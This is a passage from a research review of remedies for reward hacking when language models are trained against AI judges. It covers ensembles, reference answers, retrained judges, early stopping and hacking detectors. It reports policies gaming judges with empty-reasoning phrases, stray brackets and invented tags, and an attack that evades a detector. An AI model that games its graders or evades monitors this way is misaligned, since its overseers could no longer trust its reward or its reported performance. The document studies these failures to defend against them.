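If different judges make different mistakes, an average of their grades should be harder to exploit. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduced hacking but did not eliminate it. Ensembles worked better when their members differed from pretraining onward than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Some exploits survived because all the members made similar errors. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes the improvements in Coste and colleagues' work on reward-model ensembles as limited, and therefore also tests a more cautious rule, which rewards an answer with the lowest score that any member gives it.

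The mathematics in Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, shows why shared errors limit the gain. Write judge j's error on an answer as $c+u_j$, where c is common to all the judges and $u_j$ is judge j's own. For J judges whose errors have the same variance and are independent apart from c,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{average error})=\operatorname{Var}(c)+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J},\qquad \text{expected disagreement}=\frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u).$$

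Adding judges shrinks only the part of the error that the judges don't share. We can estimate the resulting delay from the earlier limit on a judge's average error, σ√(2K). If the averaged errors have similarly light tails, nine judges with the correlation of 0.39 reported earlier reach a given limit after 2.2 times as many nats of KL divergence as one judge, and an unlimited number of judges after 2.6 times as many. Under these assumptions, an ensemble with shared errors delays overoptimization by a roughly fixed factor.

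The common error c also doesn't appear in the formula for disagreement. If three judges all grade an answer 8, they agree equally whether it deserves an 8 or a 2. Afrin and Shihab prove that it's impossible to distinguish the two cases from the judges' scores alone. Averaging thus removes some errors but leaves shared ones that are hard to notice because the judges agree. The jury that Yue and Vance tested also kept its members' shared doubts about former states.

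In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) saw a similar outcome when they trained Qwen3-4B on school math problems with the policy itself as the judge. The reward was the log probability that the policy answered "Yes" when asked whether a solution was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly as high as with training on the answer key. When training continued much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the solutions filled up with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

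The researchers then averaged the policy's verdict with those of three frozen models from other families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in the run. The policy had found patterns of empty reasoning that most of the judges endorsed.

### Showing the judge the correct answer

Rentschler and Roberts found a cheaper remedy that worked better. They went back to the single judge and gave it the correct answers to some of the training questions. Accuracy stayed stable throughout the longer run when the judge had answers to 10% of the questions, and fell only slightly when it had 1%.

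Known answers for 1% of the questions were enough, which is surprising because the empty phrases should still have worked on the other 99%. The researchers suggest that the known answers anchor the judge's standard of correctness. The logarithm in the reward may also have helped. Suppose an exploit raises the judge's probability of "Yes" from 0.90 to 0.99 when the judge isn't given the known answer. The gain is ln(0.99/0.90), or about 0.095 per question. If the judge is given the known answer and assigns "Yes" a probability of one in 100,000 for a wrong response, the reward is −11.5. Over 100 questions, the exploit gains 9.4 on 99 of them and loses about 11.5 on the other, so it lowers the total reward. If the reward were the probability itself, the exploit would gain 8.9 and lose at most 1, so it would raise the total. Adding a few known answers could therefore help much less when grades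 are bounded, but nobody seems to have tested this.

Giving the judge a reference answer for every question removes the errors it makes because it can't solve the problem itself, but not the errors it makes in comparing the two answers. The 72-billion-parameter judge of Zhao and colleagues had a reference answer and still accepted "Thought process:", and the policies of Ackermann and colleagues used brackets and invented tags to exploit a judge that had the correct answer. In cases like these, the judge's weakness shifts from solving the mathematics to handling the answer's format.

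Training a judge to compare answers can matter more than its size. All the judges in Lyu and colleagues' experiments were given the correct answer, yet Qwen2.5-7B accepted a lone bracket on 69% of problems. xVerify, a half-billion-parameter judge built to compare answers, accepted each of the 14 test strings on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it. xVerify is the closest thing to a fix in these experiments, although it covers only known patterns on problems with a short, definite answer.

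### Retraining the judge

A judge could instead learn from the policy's latest answers. Wolf and colleagues tried this for four rounds with a small policy of 410 million parameters. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, serving as the gold standard, labeled new pairs of answers from the current policy. The researchers trained a fresh proxy on these labels and then optimized the policy against it.

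Overoptimization tended to shrink with each round of retraining the proxy. Keeping the data from every round worked best, perhaps because a proxy trained only on the newest answers can forget earlier exploits. But improvements became small after three rounds for most methods, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth under every design. Retraining removed errors that the policy had exploited, but each new proxy still had others.

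Switching to a stronger judge halfway through a run may not correct a policy that has already learned an exploit. Policies that continued from the previous round of training often failed to recover from early overoptimization. Restarting each round from the original model was reliable but lost earlier progress. With GRPO, the switch could fail if all the answers to a question use the exploit and the new judge gives them the same low grade, because GRPO learns from differences between the grades.

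Retraining the judge depends on trustworthy labels for the new answers. In Rentschler and Roberts's first setup, the policy was its own judge, so the judge's weights changed at every step, but nothing corrected its verdicts and accuracy collapsed. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a policy and judge that adapt to each other may settle into a less visible form of hacking. A judge trained on a stronger judge's labels can also inherit the stronger judge's errors, as Liu and colleagues' judges may have inherited those of gpt-oss-120b.

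For rubrics, the equivalent is to revise the criteria during training. *EvoRS* (2026) argues that fixed criteria can miss behavior that emerges only in training, and proposes a reward system that changes with the policy.

### Stopping in time

Early stopping leaves the judge's errors in place but is meant to end training before they do much harm. It would have worked well for Rentschler and Roberts, whose policy passed 90% accuracy long before the collapse. But they point out that the weakness remains, and finding the right moment to stop required labeled problems. Kenton and colleagues make the same objection for tasks without an answer key. Stopping early also helps little when a policy never improves, as happened with several of Wang's weaker judges.

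Detectors that warn when a model is gaming its judge could take the place of an answer key. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) trained models to summarize Reddit posts using the preferences of a fixed judge, and collected human ratings at ten checkpoints. The correlation between the judge's scores and the human ratings fell from 0.84 to 0.61 with GPT-4 as the judge, and from 0.79 to 0.58 with Llama-3-70B. Across the study's experiments, the detectors gave a warning a median of three checkpoints before the rate at which people preferred the trained model's answers fell below 50%.

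One of these detectors rewrites an answer's format while keeping its content, then rewrites the content while keeping the format. If the judge's score depends mostly on the format, the detector flags the answer. Human reviewers judged about 74% of the flagged answers to be real cases of hacking, and the method found 79% of all cases. It works only for exploits that the rewriting disturbs, so it would probably miss a fluent solution with a wrong sum.

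Akter and colleagues also tried a judge hardened against exploits, which reduced the share of hacked answers from 19.2% to 12.4% but did not solve the problem. When a warning from their detector triggered countermeasures during training, such as switching judges or penalizing formatting, the model's win rate with human raters rose by 8.3 percentage points. Those countermeasures change the reward, so the policy can start learning to evade the detector too. When the researchers attacked the detector knowing exactly how it worked, the share of flagged answers that were actually hacked fell to 66%.

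The same concern applies to any judge that monitors for reward hacking. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) set each judge's threshold to give a 5% false alarm rate on a fixed validation set. Training can change the answers, which can change that rate.

A held-out judge used only to decide when to stop training is under much less optimization pressure, since it compares a few dozen checkpoints instead of shaping millions of answers. It can still share the training judge's errors and so miss them. Afrin and Shihab show that a single held-out judge can also exaggerate the error that the training judges share, because its own random errors look like an error common to all of them. They propose comparing the judges with two independent standards, such as an exact checker and a held-out judge, so that the standards' separate errors cancel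 out on average. On a task with no exact checker, human ratings could take its place.
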